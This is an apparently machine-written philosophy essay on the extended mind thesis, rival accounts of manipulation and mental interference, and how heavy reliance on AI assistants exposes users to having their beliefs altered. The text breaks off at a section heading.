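# When AI Becomes Part of a User's Thinking: What Counts as Manipulation

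## When a tool counts as part of a mind

The extended mind is the philosophical view that things outside a person's body, such as a notebook, can literally be part of that person's mind. Its best-known statement is Andy Clark and David Chalmers's 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, which describes Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes in a notebook what other people would memorize. Clark and Chalmers argue that some of Otto's beliefs are in the notebook. Near the end, they list several puzzle cases, including "If Otto's notebook has been tampered with, does he believe the newly-installed information?" They doubt that every puzzle on the list has a categorical answer, and they leave this one open.

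Whether a tool can be part of a mind has practical consequences for AI assistants that it did not have for paper. An assistant may store notes about its user and compose suggestions while the user is still thinking, and the company that runs it can change both remotely. If such an assistant were part of the user's mind, changing its contents might change the user's beliefs without giving the user any reason for the new ones. This would differ from ordinary persuasion, which offers people reasons to weigh. Whether it would be manipulation depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute. But this assumes that a tool can be part of a mind, which many philosophers deny.

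### Otto, Inga and Twin Otto

The argument starts with Inga, who has no notebook. She hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Clark and Chalmers take it as plain that she believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. This is a dispositional belief, one that a person holds without having it in mind at the moment. Most beliefs are like this most of the time, and nobody thinks that Inga loses her beliefs when she falls asleep.

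Otto hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers say that even before he looked, he believed the museum was there, just as Inga did. The notebook entry does for Otto what the memory does for Inga. It sits unused until he needs it, and then, together with his wish to see the exhibition, it explains where he goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and they see no reason why only things inside the skull could play that role. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls the general rule the Parity Principle. If part of the world works in a way that we would without hesitation call cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

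Most people's first response, according to Clark, is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, which leads him to look it up and form a new belief about the street. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and answers that one could equally say Inga believes her memory holds the address, consults it, and so learns the address. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. She simply uses her memory, as Otto uses his notebook after years of practice. This seems a fair answer for Otto as Clark imagines him, but a weaker one for someone who stops each time to think "I'd better look that up", because that person does have beliefs about the notebook and acts on them.

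A third character, Twin Otto, is physically identical to Otto, but some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street, so he walks there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed all along, though falsely, that the museum was on 51st Street, which means that two men with identical brains differ in what they believe. Twin Otto made the mistake himself. If a stranger had written the wrong address in his notebook, the case would become the puzzle about tampering.

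### The four conditions

To say how far the idea reaches, Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case that make it natural to speak of belief. These are the extension conditions:

1. **Constant use.** The notebook is "a constant in Otto's life". Where its information would be relevant, "he will rarely take action without consulting it".
2. **Easy access.** The information is "directly available without difficulty".
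3. **Automatic endorsement.** On retrieving something from the notebook Otto "automatically endorses it", accepting it without a check, as people usually accept their own memories.
4. **Past conscious endorsement.** The information "has been consciously endorsed at some point in the past", and it is in the notebook "as a consequence of this endorsement".

The conditions can be met to varying degrees. Someone who rarely acts without consulting a pocket organiser is much like Otto, while someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening it is less like him. In some cases between these two, there may be no fact of the matter about whether the person has the belief.

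Clark and Chalmers were confident that the first three conditions matter. They called the status of the fourth, past endorsement, "arguable", because perhaps people can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Suppose a surgeon alters Inga's brain so that she now remembers the museum as being on 51st Street. She never considered that address and accepted it, but she would give it if asked and would walk there, so it is natural to say that she believes it. If a belief can get into the head without the person's endorsement, requiring endorsement for beliefs outside the head looks arbitrary.

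Whether Otto believes the stranger's entry depends on the fourth condition, that he endorsed the entry in the past. If belief requires this, he doesn't believe the entry, because he never endorsed it, but otherwise he believes it as soon as it is written. "The Extended Mind" leaves open whether the condition is necessary, because of the possibility of tampering.

Every party to the debate can agree that once Otto reads the altered page and accepts it, he believes that the museum is on 51st Street. They disagree only about whether the stranger had already changed Otto's mind before he read the page, or had just set him up to be deceived later. If the stranger instead erases the old entry, then on the extended view Otto has lost a belief, even if the fourth condition is required, because he did endorse that entry.

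### Reliably there and reliably right

When Clark and Chalmers call a resource "reliable", they mean that it is available when its owner needs it, like a calculator or organiser kept always to hand. Occasional gaps don't make it unreliable, since sleep and drink interrupt biological memory too. Its contents can still be wrong. Twin Otto's notebook is mistaken about the museum, but its entry counts as his belief, just as a false memory would.

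The third condition is about trust rather than accuracy. Clark's later wording is that the information should be "deemed about as trustworthy as something retrieved clearly from biological memory", so Otto has to treat the notebook as trustworthy, whether or not it is. Vold and Hernández-Orallo, in *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, also adopt a scheme from the philosopher Richard Heersmink in which reliability and trust are separate dimensions along which a tool can be more or less integrated with its user. The four conditions therefore do not rule out a tool that is always present and wholly trusted but wrong.

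The philosopher Kim Sterelny built an objection on this vulnerability. Notebooks and diaries sit in a shared space where other agents can sabotage them. The parts of one body evolved to cooperate, so signals between them need little vetting, but anything that arrives through the senses might come from someone with a motive to deceive. Clark replies that people don't vet everything they perceive. Viewers of a film clip can miss large changes to a scene, which Clark explains by saying that the brain treats the visible world as a stable store and doesn't keep its own copy. The brain can be tampered with too. Psychologists can induce false memories, and an alien who could interfere with the synapses could do worse. For Clark, whether a tool counts as part of the mind depends on how guarded the user actually is. If someone began to meddle with the notebook, and Otto noticed and grew cautious,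 the notebook would then stop being part of his mind.

That reply has an uncomfortable consequence that Clark does not draw out. If Otto detects tampering, the notebook stops being part of his mind, but if he doesn't, he trusts it as before and it remains part of his mind.

### The embedded view and its objections

Critics of the extended mind can accept that Otto depends on his notebook. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Rupert defends the embedded view, which holds that thinking depends very heavily, and often in surprising ways, on things outside the body, but that those things support a mind without being parts of it. Rupert compares this to Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert argues that we should prefer the embedded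 view, because it departs much less from ordinary ways of speaking, unless the extended view can explain something that the embedded view can't.

Rupert also argues that the fourth condition, conscious endorsement, causes problems whether its defenders drop it or keep it. If they drop it, the other three conditions absurdly imply that almost any adult with a telephone already has a true belief about the number of every listed person in the country, because that adult can ring directory enquiries, does so when a number is needed, and accepts whatever number the operator reads out. If they keep it, nothing outside the person counts as a belief until an inner process has approved it. That privileges the inside after all, and makes it more natural to say that a mind is using a notebook than that the notebook is part of the mind. Rupert considers requiring only that the person caused the record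 to exist, but rejects this because someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke and understand none of it.

Critics worry that the view gives people absurdly many beliefs, a problem they call "cognitive bloat". In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers replies that the third condition removes some of these beliefs, that the fourth could remove more, and that he would accept the rest as surprising but true. This reply is consistent, but hard to accept for anyone who does not already find the view attractive. It also does not resolve the other half of Rupert's dilemma. A defender can keep the fourth condition and admit that the inner part of the system has a special role, as Rupert allows, but then has a weaker case that the notebook is more than a very useful object.

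Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke: why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that defenders of the extended mind observe that a thing is closely connected to a thinker and wrongly conclude that it is part of the thinker's cognition. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. A motor nerve, for example, is coupled to the muscle it controls but isn't part of the muscle. They say an account of what makes any process cognitive would settle the matter, and they propose that cognition must involve content that is not borrowed. Ink marks on a page have meaning only because people have agreed on what they mean, whereas brain states, on their view, have meaning without any such convention.

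Adams and Aizawa's charge is a good warning, since "My phone is always with me, so it is part of my mind" commits exactly the fallacy they describe. It is less successful as a refutation of Clark and Chalmers, because their argument relies on the role the notebook plays, not merely on its connection to the person. Chalmers makes this reply. On borrowed content, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. Most people would call that memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that extended cognition is logically possible but deny that human beings actually have it.

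The next dispute is over how alike two roles have to be. Rupert points out that someone who tracked a conversation by writing notes and flipping back through them would ruin the conversation, so paper and working memory are hardly the same kind of thing. Adams and Aizawa add that biological memory follows regularities that notebooks do not share, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list. Clark agrees that the processes differ but says this doesn't matter, because information counts as a dispositional belief if it plays the right coarse role, which means that people typically trust it and it guides what they say and do in roughly the usual way. He argues that demanding a closer match would deny such beliefs to aliens with slightly better recall than ours. Clark also admits that he has no further argument for anyone whose intuitions differ, and that is probably where this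 part of the debate stands.

Chalmers thinks most of these objections are weak and that the strongest by far is a different one, that perception and action mark the edges of the mind. On this view, mental processes happen between sensing and acting, but Otto has to look at his notebook and write in it, as he would with any other object. By contrast, Clark's character Diva loses the ability to do division after slight brain damage and regains it through an external silicon circuit connected to her brain. Even Rupert, Adams and Aizawa allow that Diva's cognition would extend into the circuit. Chalmers argues that her case differs from Otto's because she does not have to perceive the circuit. He has therefore restated the thesis so that it concerns only things a person interacts with through perception and action.

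In reply, Chalmers rejects the boundary and accepts that this means revising the ordinary concept of mind. He argues that beliefs matter because they explain what people do, and Otto's entries explain his behaviour much as Inga's memories explain hers, although Otto has to read his. Chalmers does not think the objection is decisive, but he also admits to some doubts about the extended mind. An AI assistant that reaches its user through a screen or loudspeaker is comparable to Otto's case, which is still disputed. An assistant wired into the brain would be comparable to Diva's, where the leading critics have already conceded.

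### AI extenders

José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold brought this debate to artificial intelligence in *AI Extenders* (2019). They define a cognitive extender as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to the person so as to "enable, aid, enhance, or improve cognition". The definition also requires that the person lose all of this benefit, or more, when the extender is removed. The loss can exceed the benefit because of atrophy, since a person who has relied on a tool for years may manage worse without it than before they had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender in which AI technology is directly responsible for the ability the person gains.

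The paper distinguishes extending a person's mind from two other ways of using AI. Someone who sends off a novel and gets back a finished translation has outsourced the job without extending their mind. A person and a machine may also work as a pair, written A + E. An extended person, written A[E], is a single agent who acts with the tool built in.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always has a navigation app running and doesn't question its instructions as long as things seem to be going well. She pays little attention to street signs. She gets around the city very competently with the app but would hardly be able to navigate without it.

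The driver does well on the first two extension conditions, and on the third as long as nothing seems wrong. She fails the fourth, past endorsement, because the app worked out this afternoon's route only a moment ago. The same is true of anything a system has just generated, since no one can have endorsed it before it existed. Anyone who claims that newly generated directions are already among the driver's beliefs has to give up the fourth condition, and then faces Rupert's telephone directory objection again.

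We could instead say that the app extends her *navigating* but not her beliefs. Clark and Chalmers argue for extended processes separately from extended beliefs, using the video game Tetris as their example. Players can turn a falling shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time taken to choose the button, but need about 1,000 to turn it in their heads. They often turn it on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers count this turning as part of the player's thinking, without requiring past endorsement.

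Vold and Hernández-Orallo use "AI extender" in a strong sense, for an AI that is literally part of its user's cognitive system, unlike a mere "cognitive assistant". Others use the term more loosely. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that people ought not to endorse a language model's output automatically, so a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". It then recommends the term "AI extender" for such models on the ground that the term does not require automatic endorsement. That usage fits a weaker definition better than the strong one. In the weaker sense, an AI extender is an AI system so closely joined to a person's thinking that it is a *candidate* for being part of it. This sense is more useful for ethics because it picks out the systems worth worrying about before anyone has settled whether they are literally part of a person's mind.

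### What turns on the difference

Clark and Chalmers suggest in one sentence that, on their view, interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Hernández-Orallo and Vold go further, arguing that nobody should interfere with an extended mind without permission. The law mostly treats a damaged device as a matter of ownership and compensation, which they argue is inadequate for an extender.

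Interfering with a tool can still be wrong on the embedded view. Telakivi and colleagues observe that a person's agency depends on the tool whether it is part of her cognition or only a cause acting on it, and the taxi driver would be just as lost either way. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly argues that even if an AI system people reason with is only scaffolding, whoever systematically disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what the disruption cuts off.

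Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind changes how we describe the stranger's act. If it is, the stranger who alters it has done something close to what the surgeon did to Inga, even before Otto opens the notebook. If the notebook is only something Otto uses, the stranger has damaged his property and set him up to be deceived, but has not yet affected his mind.

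## Persuasion, manipulation and interference with a mind

Other people besides the stranger with the pen could send Otto to 51st Street. A friend could persuade him that the museum has moved there by showing him the museum's announcement and explaining why it is genuine. The friend could instead lie, knowing that the museum is still on 53rd Street. Or an intruder could change "53rd" to "51st" in Otto's notebook while he sleeps, imitating his handwriting. Most people would say that only the friend who shows him the announcement treats Otto properly. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the lie and the forgery, and about whether the intruder has manipulated Otto.

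### Persuasion, coercion and what is left

The friend with the announcement uses rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh. Coercion changes a person's options, typically through a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who say that coercion involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A mugging victim may think clearly about a very bad choice. Joseph Raz says that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

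Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think is wrong. In the encyclopedia's running example, Irving has failed to persuade Tonya to do what he wants, so he might make her feel guilty, nag her, exaggerate the benefits, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. These are all recognisably manipulation, but "neither persuasion nor coercion" can't be the whole definition, because it also covers wearing a good suit to an interview. The suit isn't rational persuasion, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a candidate is usually like, but few people would call wearing it manipulative.

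An account of manipulation therefore has to specify what else is involved. It doesn't have to imply that manipulation is always wrong. Suppose Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb, and Irving, an interrogator, tricks her into revealing where it is. He has manipulated her, and he was probably right to do so.

### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason altogether would exclude nearly all real cases. It would cover subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as its reputation suggests. People would buy a Coke because of a message too brief to notice, without weighing anything, and almost everyone would call this manipulation. But Tonya thinks about the guilt that Irving has stirred up and whether to give in to it, so he has not bypassed her reason in this strict sense. The same goes for nagging and emotional blackmail.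 Widening the definition to cover any influence that isn't rational makes it too broad, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry explains. Graphic warnings about smoking would then count as manipulation, and so would wearing a suit to an interview.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of". According to Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), the concealment has to succeed. For example, if the Trojans had looked inside the horse, the Greeks would only have attempted to manipulate them.

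This view fits the case of a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation. The surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, knowing that fewer people agree when told that 10 per cent die. The patient doesn't know that the wording made a difference. The view also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly. Klenk explains why it is hard to separate them in any other way. When someone influences me openly, it is hard to say what was wrong with it if I go along willingly, and it starts to look like coercion if I go along unwillingly.

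Klenk rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, and the counterexamples are convincing. People who are being guilt-tripped often know it, as do parents whose teenager nags them for a new phone. Some philosophers have replied that only the manipulator's intention needs to be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious too. Concealment is still a good reason to worry about an influence, because it makes the influence harder to resist.

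### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes a manipulator as working a person's three "psychological levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Noggle defines manipulation as the attempt to move someone's levers away from these ideals. Lying is therefore manipulation, because a liar tries to produce a belief that the liar thinks is false.

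The account works best for Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who convinces Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful largely through hints, red herrings and a misplaced handkerchief. It also covers smaller cases, such as Noggle's example in which Mary has to cancel a picnic. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when only disappointment would be appropriate, and he can do this without saying anything false.

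The ideals that matter are the manipulator's own, so a friend who passes on a false rumour about the museum in good faith has misled Otto but has not manipulated him. Jason Hanna would instead judge the fault objectively, by whether the resulting belief or reason is actually bad.

Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, offers several counterexamples. In one, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. This is emotional blackmail, but Mark isn't trying to give Carola a false belief or an unreasonable feeling. Noggle's paper has an answer for some such cases. When Hansel sulks because it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant, he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than she should. That answer works less well for Mark, because a sincere threat of self-harm deserves a good deal of weight.

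In 2025 Noggle widened the theory to say that all manipulation induces a mistake, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgement. But Carola may not be making that mistake either, since she could think it best to eat a bad lunch to stop her husband hurting himself.

Mark's threat fits better with accounts of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced and could refuse, but finds refusing awkward and takes the drug. Iago is the counterexample here, because he can deceive Othello without pressuring him. Most writers on pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate people.

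The obvious compromise is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and Joel Rudinow defended a similar view in 1978. This definition covers far more cases than trickery or pressure alone, but it doesn't explain why two such different things should count as the same wrong.

### Reasons and carelessness

There are two more recent approaches to finding what trickery and pressure have in common. One focuses on the target's ability to respond to reasons. Moti Gorin defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and adds that this can happen without bypassing or subverting anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo (2025) holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action, so that those people do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. On Renzo's account, the manipulator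 uses the target's own reasoning. Iago's plan, for example, depends on Othello reasoning his way to murder.

Renzo's view also explains why manipulation for someone's own good can still be objectionable. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, begins to waver, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. She does what she has most reason to do, and Irving wants what is best for her. But he has still imposed an end on her when he should have left her to pursue her own.

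The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, is that "reasons" can mean several things. They might be the reasons the facts provide or the reasons a person has, given what they believe, and a manipulator can interfere with one and not the other. One of Klenk's examples is a hard case for Renzo in particular. A politician cares nothing for the environment but sees that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk considers this manipulation. Yet the voters have responded to good reasons, and if she keeps her promises, it is hard to say how they fell short.

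Klenk's own proposal is that manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. Klenk calls this careless influence in the 2021 paper and negligent influence in "Interpersonal Manipulation". The politician is careless in this sense, and so is a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it and doesn't mind whether they ever see a reason to eat it. Neither needs to intend anyone to believe or do anything unreasonable. This makes the account attractive to people who want to argue that software can manipulate, though whether a manipulator must be an agent with intentions is a separate dispute.

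The interview suit is a problem for Klenk's account too. The candidate probably chose it because it makes a good impression, not because it reveals a reason to hire them. Klenk could accept that this is mild manipulation, but then the word would cover a lot of conduct that nobody minds.

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, whose instances resemble clear cases to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether it is objectionable. This is sensible advice for Otto's notebook, where the unusual feature is that someone may have used a pen to change what Otto believes, without communicating with him. None of the accounts so far was developed with that in mind.

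### Mental interference

Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, treats interference with a mind as a separate category from other kinds of influence. Suppose you want someone to believe that it will soon rain. You could truthfully tell her that the forecasters expect it, or point at the dark clouds, and either would influence her mind without interfering with it. If you produced the same belief by electrically stimulating her brain, you would interfere with her mind, even if it did then rain. Douglas sees a large grey area between these extremes, which includes deception, threats and framing effects.

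The 2024 article starts from a deliberately narrow sufficient condition for interference: altering someone's mental states by purely physical means, with no mental process involved. Electrodes and secretly administered drugs qualify. Douglas then gives an example that suggests this is too narrow. Your housemate Lucien recently heard some good news while a lamp was buzzing, and he unconsciously associates the two. So you play a buzzing sound beside him while he sleeps, and his gloomy dream becomes a little less gloomy. Your influence works through a mental process, but it still looks like interference.

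The later book, Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026), covers such cases. It defines the right against mental interference as protecting people from some actions that change what is in their minds through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". The clearest examples are still drugs and brain stimulation without consent, but psychological methods can also qualify, including subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which condition players to keep playing. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) presents mental interference as a further category alongside manipulation, coercion and persuasion. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) addresses the same boundary by describing what people are entitled to do, which is to form their attitudes in the light of reasons.

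A process is sensitive to reasons if changing the relevant reasons would change its result. The person who hears the forecast would not have expected rain if the forecasters had predicted sun, or if she had known you were a habitual liar. The electrodes would have made her expect rain whatever the sky looked like.

Lies are harder to classify because it is unclear where the process starts. The whole process, from the friend's decision to lie to Otto's new belief, is insensitive to where the museum is, since the friend would have said "51st Street" wherever it was. But the part that happens in Otto is sensitive to reasons, because he would not have believed the friend if he had walked past the museum that morning.

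Another of Douglas's examples suggests that an influence interferes with a mind unless the person whose mind changes is the one responding to the facts. Douglas says that a devious neuroscientist who tinkers with my beliefs without my knowledge surely interferes with my mind. On Noggle's account she may not manipulate me, because manipulation requires that I end up with a false, irrational or otherwise faulty mental state. If she installs only true beliefs, after careful checking, the whole chain responds to the facts, but she still interferes with my mind, presumably because my own judgement had no part in the change. On this reading, an ordinary lie falls outside Douglas's category, or near its edge, however wrong it is for other reasons.

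The means of influence matter for bodies too. In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) observe that making someone retch by telling a disgusting story does not violate their bodily integrity, while making them retch by spiking their drink does. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short piece about one page of the book, Douglas suggests that an interference may also be worse if it alters a more important mental state. A state can be important because many others depend on it, or just because the person cares about it. The address of a museum may matter little to Otto on either count, while the name of his doctor would matter more. Douglas is unsure whether the later effects of an interference should count.

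Everyday influence is a problem for Douglas too. Wearing perfume on a date may produce attraction without engaging anyone's reasoning, and the 2024 article leaves open how to define interference so that it includes the buzzing sound but not the perfume. The book's qualifications, "some actions" and "significantly", allow perfume to be excluded but don't by themselves explain why it should be.

### Direct and indirect routes into a mind

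Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, two legal scholars, distinguish indirect from direct interventions by the route they take. Indirect interventions reach a person through the senses and pass through the mind's own processing. Direct interventions are "stimuli reaching the brain by other routes than sensual perception", in words quoted in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. A speech is indirect, and so is a subliminal image, because the eyes take it in even if the viewer doesn't notice it. A drug or an electric current is direct.

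The route by which an influence reaches the mind matters because it affects how much control people have over that influence. People can think about what they see and hear, question it, and decide what to make of it. They have less control when they don't consciously notice what they perceive, and very little over a current in the brain. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* concludes that an electrode's physical contact with the nervous system matters less than its power to change mental states without conscious, rational processing. *Why Means Matter* argues that the distinction between routes is legally important because their causal pathways differ, and this argument doesn't assume that mind and brain are separate things.

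Bublitz and Merkel treat subliminal images as indirect, but Douglas includes them among his examples of interference because his definition depends on whether the process responds to reasons, not on whether it goes through the eyes. Douglas had earlier compared seeing a colour that happens to reduce aggression, through some brute subconscious process, with taking a chemical that does the same. *What is Criminal Rehabilitation?* reports that he denies that the difference between the two is morally significant.

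Neil Levy makes the more general argument that indirect interventions also often work by bypassing people's psychological capacities, and that they cause far more injustice, harm and inequality than direct ones. Jesper Ryberg, drawing on Daniel Kahneman's work, similarly says that people can sometimes control what reaches them through the senses but quite often can't. If bypassing these capacities is what makes brain interventions troubling, then indirect interventions that bypass them are troubling too.

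This is a parity argument, on which inner and outer interventions should be judged by the same standard, and it can be made with or without the extended mind. Someone who thinks that Otto's notebook is part of his mind can say that altering it is like altering his brain, because both are alterations of Otto. Someone who holds the embedded view has to argue from the reason that altering a brain is wrong. If the reason is that the person has no chance to judge the change, then altering a notebook is wrong to the extent that it also denies him that chance. Only the first version depends on where the mind ends, but the second supports a weaker objection to altering the notebook, because Otto has to look at the page before it can affect him and so has some chance to judge it.

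Parity can also make brain interventions look more acceptable. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* describes Douglas using ordinary examples this way. A serial philanderer might avoid situations that arouse unwanted desires, and someone who feels too little for the global poor might use a television to increase their sympathy. If changing one's emotions like this is permissible, changing them biomedically may be too. But both people act on themselves, so the examples don't support secretly changing someone else's emotions by either method.

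### The museum example under each account

The table applies the accounts to the two friends and the intruder. In the last two rows, the question is whether the act is mental interference or a direct intervention, not whether it is manipulation.

| Account | Friend argues | Friend lies | Intruder rewrites the entry | Does the intruder's case depend on where the mind ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly | No | No | Yes, if the entry is part of Otto's mind; otherwise doubtful | Yes |
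| Hidden influence | No | Yes, if hiding one's aim is enough | Yes, once it affects him | Only for when it happens |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin, Renzo) | No | Yes, if the facts provide the reasons | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Careless influence (Klenk) | No, if the friend argues in order to show Otto the reasons | Yes | Yes | No |
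| Mental interference (Douglas) | No | Doubtful | Yes, if the entry is part of Otto's mind; otherwise much like the lie | Yes |
| Direct intervention (Bublitz and Merkel) | No | No | No, as they word it | Yes, if "brain" becomes "mind" |

The fifth row includes a condition about facts because Otto behaves sensibly after the lie. A trusted friend has told him that the museum is on 51st Street, so given what he believes, he has good reason to go there. He lacks a good reason only if we judge by where the museum actually is. Gorin and Renzo need to judge reasons by the facts, or at least by the facts as the liar sees them, if they are to condemn the most ordinary form of deception.

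On most accounts of manipulation, the intruder does wrong whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his mind. For Noggle, trying to give Otto a false belief is enough, whether Otto acquires the belief when the entry is written or when he reads it. But where Otto's mind ends does affect what kind of manipulation this is. In a footnote, Noggle distinguishes influencing someone "from the inside" from altering their circumstances, and likens the first to riding a horse and the second to herding cattle.

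Rudinow's best-known example involves changing both beliefs and situations. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes it and brings him in. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules force her to admit him, so he has changed her situation but not her beliefs. On the extended view, the intruder changes Otto's beliefs immediately. On the embedded view, the intruder first changes Otto's situation, and changes his beliefs only when Otto reads the entry, much as Iago does to Othello with the handkerchief.

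Whether an act falls into Douglas's category depends much more on where the mind's boundary lies. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the intruder alters his mind overnight without involving his judgement. This holds even if a belief requires past endorsement, since overwriting the old address removes a belief that Otto had endorsed.

Douglas is willing to accept results like this. If minds extend beyond the body, tearing a page out of someone's diary infringes the right against mental interference. Douglas also offers doubters a narrower right that covers only the parts of the mind inside the body. If the notebook is merely something Otto uses, the process to judge is his reading of the page the next morning. His reading still responds to reasons a little, since he would hesitate over strange handwriting or an address he knew to be a car park, so this case is closer to the lie than to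 the electrodes.

Bublitz and Merkel define a direct intervention by how a stimulus reaches the brain, which gives an odd result on the extended view. What the intruder writes in Otto's notebook reaches his brain only through his eyes, so it does not count as direct. Yet on the extended view, the intruder has already changed Otto's mind without his perceiving anything, which is the loss of control that the distinction between direct and indirect interventions was supposed to pick out. Anyone who accepts the extended mind and wants to keep the distinction would have to define it by how an influence reaches the mind instead.

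The disagreement is sharpest if we change one fact. Suppose the museum really has moved to 51st Street, and the intruder, who knows this, corrects Otto's notebook to save him a wasted walk. This is still hidden influence, but it is not trickery, because the intruder is trying to give Otto a true belief. It is also hard to see how the correction makes Otto respond badly to his reasons. Klenk's answer would depend on whether the intruder chose the notebook as a good way to show Otto the fact or simply to avoid having to convince him. For Douglas, if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, correcting it without his consent is interference, just as falsifying it was and just as it is when the neuroscientist installs only true beliefs. If the notebook isn't part of his mind, the intruder has told Otto the truth in an unusual way, and Otto's remaining complaint is that someone went through his things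 and wrote in his notebook without asking.

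## How constant access, reliability and automatic endorsement change a user's exposure

Otto can complain about the intruder only if he finds out, and he is unlikely to if he meets the extension conditions. He rarely acts without his notebook, can open it in a moment, and accepts what he reads there without checking it. Clark and Chalmers chose these features because they make the notebook resemble a memory, but these features also make Otto easy to deceive. On the embedded view, the notebook is not part of his mind, but he is just as exposed because he depends on it just as heavily.

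### Constant use

An assistant on a phone goes wherever its owner goes, so it can be as constant in someone's life as Otto's notebook, but that depends on the person. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot on the same page. Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. In one of the three experiments, 170 of the 485 participants used it once or never, so they did not come close to meeting the first condition, constancy, even with the assistant in front of them.

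People who use a tool constantly lose many chances to discover its errors by accident. If Otto leaves his notebook at home, he has to ask a passer-by where the museum is, and may learn that his entry is wrong. Someone who doubts an assistant's answer can immediately ask the same assistant about it, but a second answer from the same source is weak support for the first.

Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, describes people who keep asking AI systems for one more explanation or comparison without writing, deciding or testing anything. Adhikari models their perceived knowledge, $K^p$, and their actual knowledge, $K^a$. Perceived knowledge rises when answers are fluent, new or reassuring, and falls when the user discovers a gap. Actual knowledge rises when the user combines ideas or recalls them unaided, and falls when the assistant does that work instead. The difference $K^p - K^a$ should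 therefore widen over a long session in which the user never puts the assistant aside. Nobody has estimated the model's parameters, so it remains a hypothesis. But it suggests why time away from the assistant matters, since people often discover that they don't understand something when they try to explain it without help.

Constant use may also weaken a user's ability to check what the AI tells them. Clark told New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading", because people who hand more over to their devices use their own brains less and then hand over still more. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI system's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. Doctors who have lost some of their diagnostic skill are presumably also worse at judging the system's advice.

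In the New Scientist article, Clark worries that online services might become unavailable, for instance in a power cut. Users would then have to manage alone and would see how much they had come to depend on them. They would get no such warning if somebody manipulated them by altering a service that kept working.

### Easy access, and for whom

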